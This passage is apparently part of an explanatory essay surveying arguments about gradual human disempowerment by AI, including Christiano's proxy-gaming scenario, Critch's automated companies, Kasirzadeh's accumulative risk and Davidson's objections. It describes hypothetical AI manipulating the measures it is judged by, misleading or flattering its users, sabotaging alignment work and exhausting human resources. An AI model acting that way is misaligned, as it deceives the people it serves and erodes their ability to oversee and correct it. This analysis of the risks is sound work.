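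| Young people stop training for jobs that AI will soon do | The skills to run offices, hospitals and power stations | Years of training, with few people left to teach |
| AI replaces most soldiers and police | Officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd | Persuading the government, since nobody could force it |
| AI drafts and interprets the laws | Laws that people can understand | Trusting AI to explain what to change |

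The fourth change does the most damage because it removes the last resort, an army that can turn against the government. The Romanian army did so in 1989, but an automated army might obey whoever was in office.

None of this is permanent disempowerment yet by Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, because in every case in the table, a government that wanted to restore its citizens' power could still do so if it accepted the resulting losses.

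Competition between countries would raise that cost. Suppose the country goes back to human workers and its economy grows by 3 percent a year, while an equally rich neighbor relies on AI and grows by 10 percent. After ten years the neighbor's economy is nearly twice as large. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries whose people have the least power could end up with the strongest economies. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and to be ineffective unless many countries adopt them.

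Countries that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, are a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should start taxing AI use now, before they lose any incentive to look after citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have long given citizens jobs, subsidies and free health care, but they don't let citizens choose who rules.

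The Gulf states are therefore closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get food or keep basic freedoms. Norway is a more hopeful case because it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that institutions can survive such wealth if they are strong before it arrives. But Norwegians still did the country's work and staffed its army.

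Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would protect people's incomes, but it could also make people more dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The economy would no longer have to meet people's needs by itself, so their welfare would depend on whether the state kept supporting them.

### Earlier accounts by Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh

Paul Christiano described a similar loss in the first half of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). AI learns by trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure quickly. Companies and governments would therefore give it measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as fewer reported crimes rather than fewer crimes.

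Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. An AI told to reduce reports could prevent half the burglaries, which would leave 300 reports. Or it could make reporting so tedious that only 250 victims bother. The second plan would produce fewer reports, even though all 1,000 burglaries would still happen.

At first people would notice and choose a better measure, perhaps a survey of residents. But a more capable AI might learn to influence the survey. Christiano expects the job of fixing the measures to become too complex for people, who would then give it to AI that also pursued something easy to measure. Meanwhile people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. He thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone off course. (The second half of his essay is about AI systems that seek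 influence and cause a sudden breakdown.)

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). In one of them, companies buy software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, until they can mine, build and repair everything they need without human workers. They continue to sell people cheap goods, so courts see no harm to consumers, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone understands the danger, a government that tried to shut down the companies would also have to fight the people who depend on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

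In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers, and the ending is the same. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will probably get there even if one of them wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Shutting down one AI system or company would leave the others under the same pressure to automate. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would die out after gradually ceding control in this way, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

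Competition only partly explains why the humans in these stories lose. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as quickly and pay them the profits. Critch's companies stop serving people partly because their software is misaligned, since training has given it goals that nobody can read.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals hack household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed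 before 2025. People could have managed each problem separately, but together they are dangerous because, as in Carlsmith's long-term correlation, each one arrives before people have recovered from the last.

Kasirzadeh's path still ends in a final shock, and the case for resilience applies directly because people could repair the grid or restore trust before that shock. Gradual disempowerment needs no final shock and could happen even while the grid worked better than ever.

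*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while humans lose power. The objection seems stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario, where failing markets and power grids might stop society from building better AI, than against the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, where the economy is booming.

### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

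Christiano's AI is mildly misaligned. It pursues a measure that its users never wanted for its own sake, though it needn't be plotting anything. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every system did what its user asked. Suppose every employer tells an AI to cut labor costs, and every AI succeeds. Each employer is satisfied, but together they have left their customers without wages. No AI in this example is misaligned, so making AI obey its users wouldn't solve the problem.

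In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that everyone would lose power if AI were aligned. He finds the argument for gradual disempowerment most convincing when it either relies on misalignment or ends with a few people holding all the power. He sees no reason why presidents and company heads would also lose control if AI served them faithfully. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Most people might still be powerless under a small elite, but some humans could decide to change course.

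Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI serves. A government's AI might serve the institution instead of the person in charge. British officials collect taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how much they collect or what happens to the money. Ministers could likewise end up approving decisions they had no real power to change.

Davidson asked why the ministers wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Another participant objected that kings hadn't lost power quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. That history looks more like a takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual loss that nobody noticed.

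### Property, votes and honest advice

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own capital. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it. They could also give everyone a fund to invest and let them spend only the returns. At a return of 5 percent, a fund of $400,000 would pay $20,000 a year without the government having to approve each payment.

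But owners need a state that protects their property. Davidson answers that this is already true. A participant replied on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings won't starve if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. If people could no longer support themselves by working, one bad government could leave its citizens with no means of survival.

Wealth also doesn't guarantee influence when the economy is changing quickly. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost power to factory owners. Christiano imagines shareholders whose AI advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world when it isn't.

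People could also vote to limit AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might fail by 2049. In its scenario, elections continue, but representatives mostly approve recommendations from AI systems that nobody understands. Governments rush money to industries that visibly collapse and neglect the slower decline in people's economic role.

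This would make things worse only if voters have real influence now. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions respond to people well enough to correct mistakes. If institutions don't, people have less influence to lose but are also less likely to stop the process.

Truthful AI could help by warning people in time. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few countries and companies could ask their AI whether they were about to lose power, and then agree to prevent it. A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that some leaders might knowingly accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a century and left everything to AI afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up.

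Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view. In this scenario, companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users, and people come to treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. To keep up with everyone else, people use AI that spends more than 99 percent of its effort on its own worthless projects. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to cooperate to stop this, and many of them no longer consider it a loss. Davidson found the scenario coherent but unlikely.

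He doubts in particular that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If it were well-meaning enough to leave humans in power, people could set millions of copies to work on alignment, and each improvement would help with the next. If it sabotaged that work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. The coauthor replied that aligned AI might perform worse, so companies that knew how to build it might still use something else for fear of losing to competitors.

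### Attempts to model and measure the loss

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy's income goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. These figures are hard to interpret. For example, AI agents write most of the code at leading AI companies, but that doesn't show whether engineers there have lost control of what they build. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this problem and suggests also interviewing people about how they use AI.

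*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It counts a user as disempowered if the AI leaves them with a distorted picture of reality, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that go against their own values. Taking the AI's advice doesn't count by itself. This measure could reveal some of the harm to individuals, but a person might think clearly, act on their own values and still have no influence over the economy or the state.

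*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual disempowerment as a chain in which companies adopt capable AI, people lose their jobs, and finally can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many humans belong to decisive coalitions, meaning groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. Suppose nine officials set a city's budget by majority vote, and one after another they start letting the same AI choose their votes. After four have done so, the other five can still outvote the AI, but once a fifth does, the AI controls the budget. The fifth official did the same thing as the first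 four, so someone watching the officials one at a time would notice nothing unusual.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to check whether they could return decisions to humans, which requires keeping people who know how to make them. A tax office could test this by having its staff work without AI for a week each year. The test would give an early sign of the third change in the table, while some people could still train replacements.

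### Whether slowness helps people correct course

Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason to leave most of this work for later. People will understand the problem much better once it begins, and they will have better AI to help them. Preparing for a sudden takeover is more urgent because by the time people see one coming, it may be too late to act.

Slow change helps if people notice the problem faster than they lose the power to fix it. Suppose 10 percent of people want to reverse the process, and forcing the government to act would take 50 percent. Support grows by five percentage points a year, but growing dependence on AI raises the share needed by the same amount. The gap stays at 40 points, and after ten years a reversal would need everyone's support. If slower adoption of AI means that the share needed rises by only one point a year, support reaches that share after ten years, at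 60 percent.

But people may notice the problem mainly through the changes AI causes, and then slower adoption would also slow the growth of support. If both figures rise by one point a year, the gap again stays at 40 points. Slower adoption therefore helps most when people can learn about the danger before it harms them, which is a good reason to measure human influence now.

The process might not be slow by ordinary standards. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that it is "gradual" only compared with the usual takeover stories. On Critch's dates, most of it would happen within about a decade, which is less time than it takes to raise and train a new generation of workers.

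Slowness probably helps in the early stages, when workers still have their skills and the government still needs their taxes, but much less once most people rely on AI for their income and a machine army protects the government. Davidson's advice to wait is reasonable for problems that people could fix just as easily later, such as a badly designed tax on AI, but risky for changes that remove people's ability to fix other problems. A country could decide now to keep enough human soldiers and trained officials to run itself without AI, which will be easier while it still employs them.
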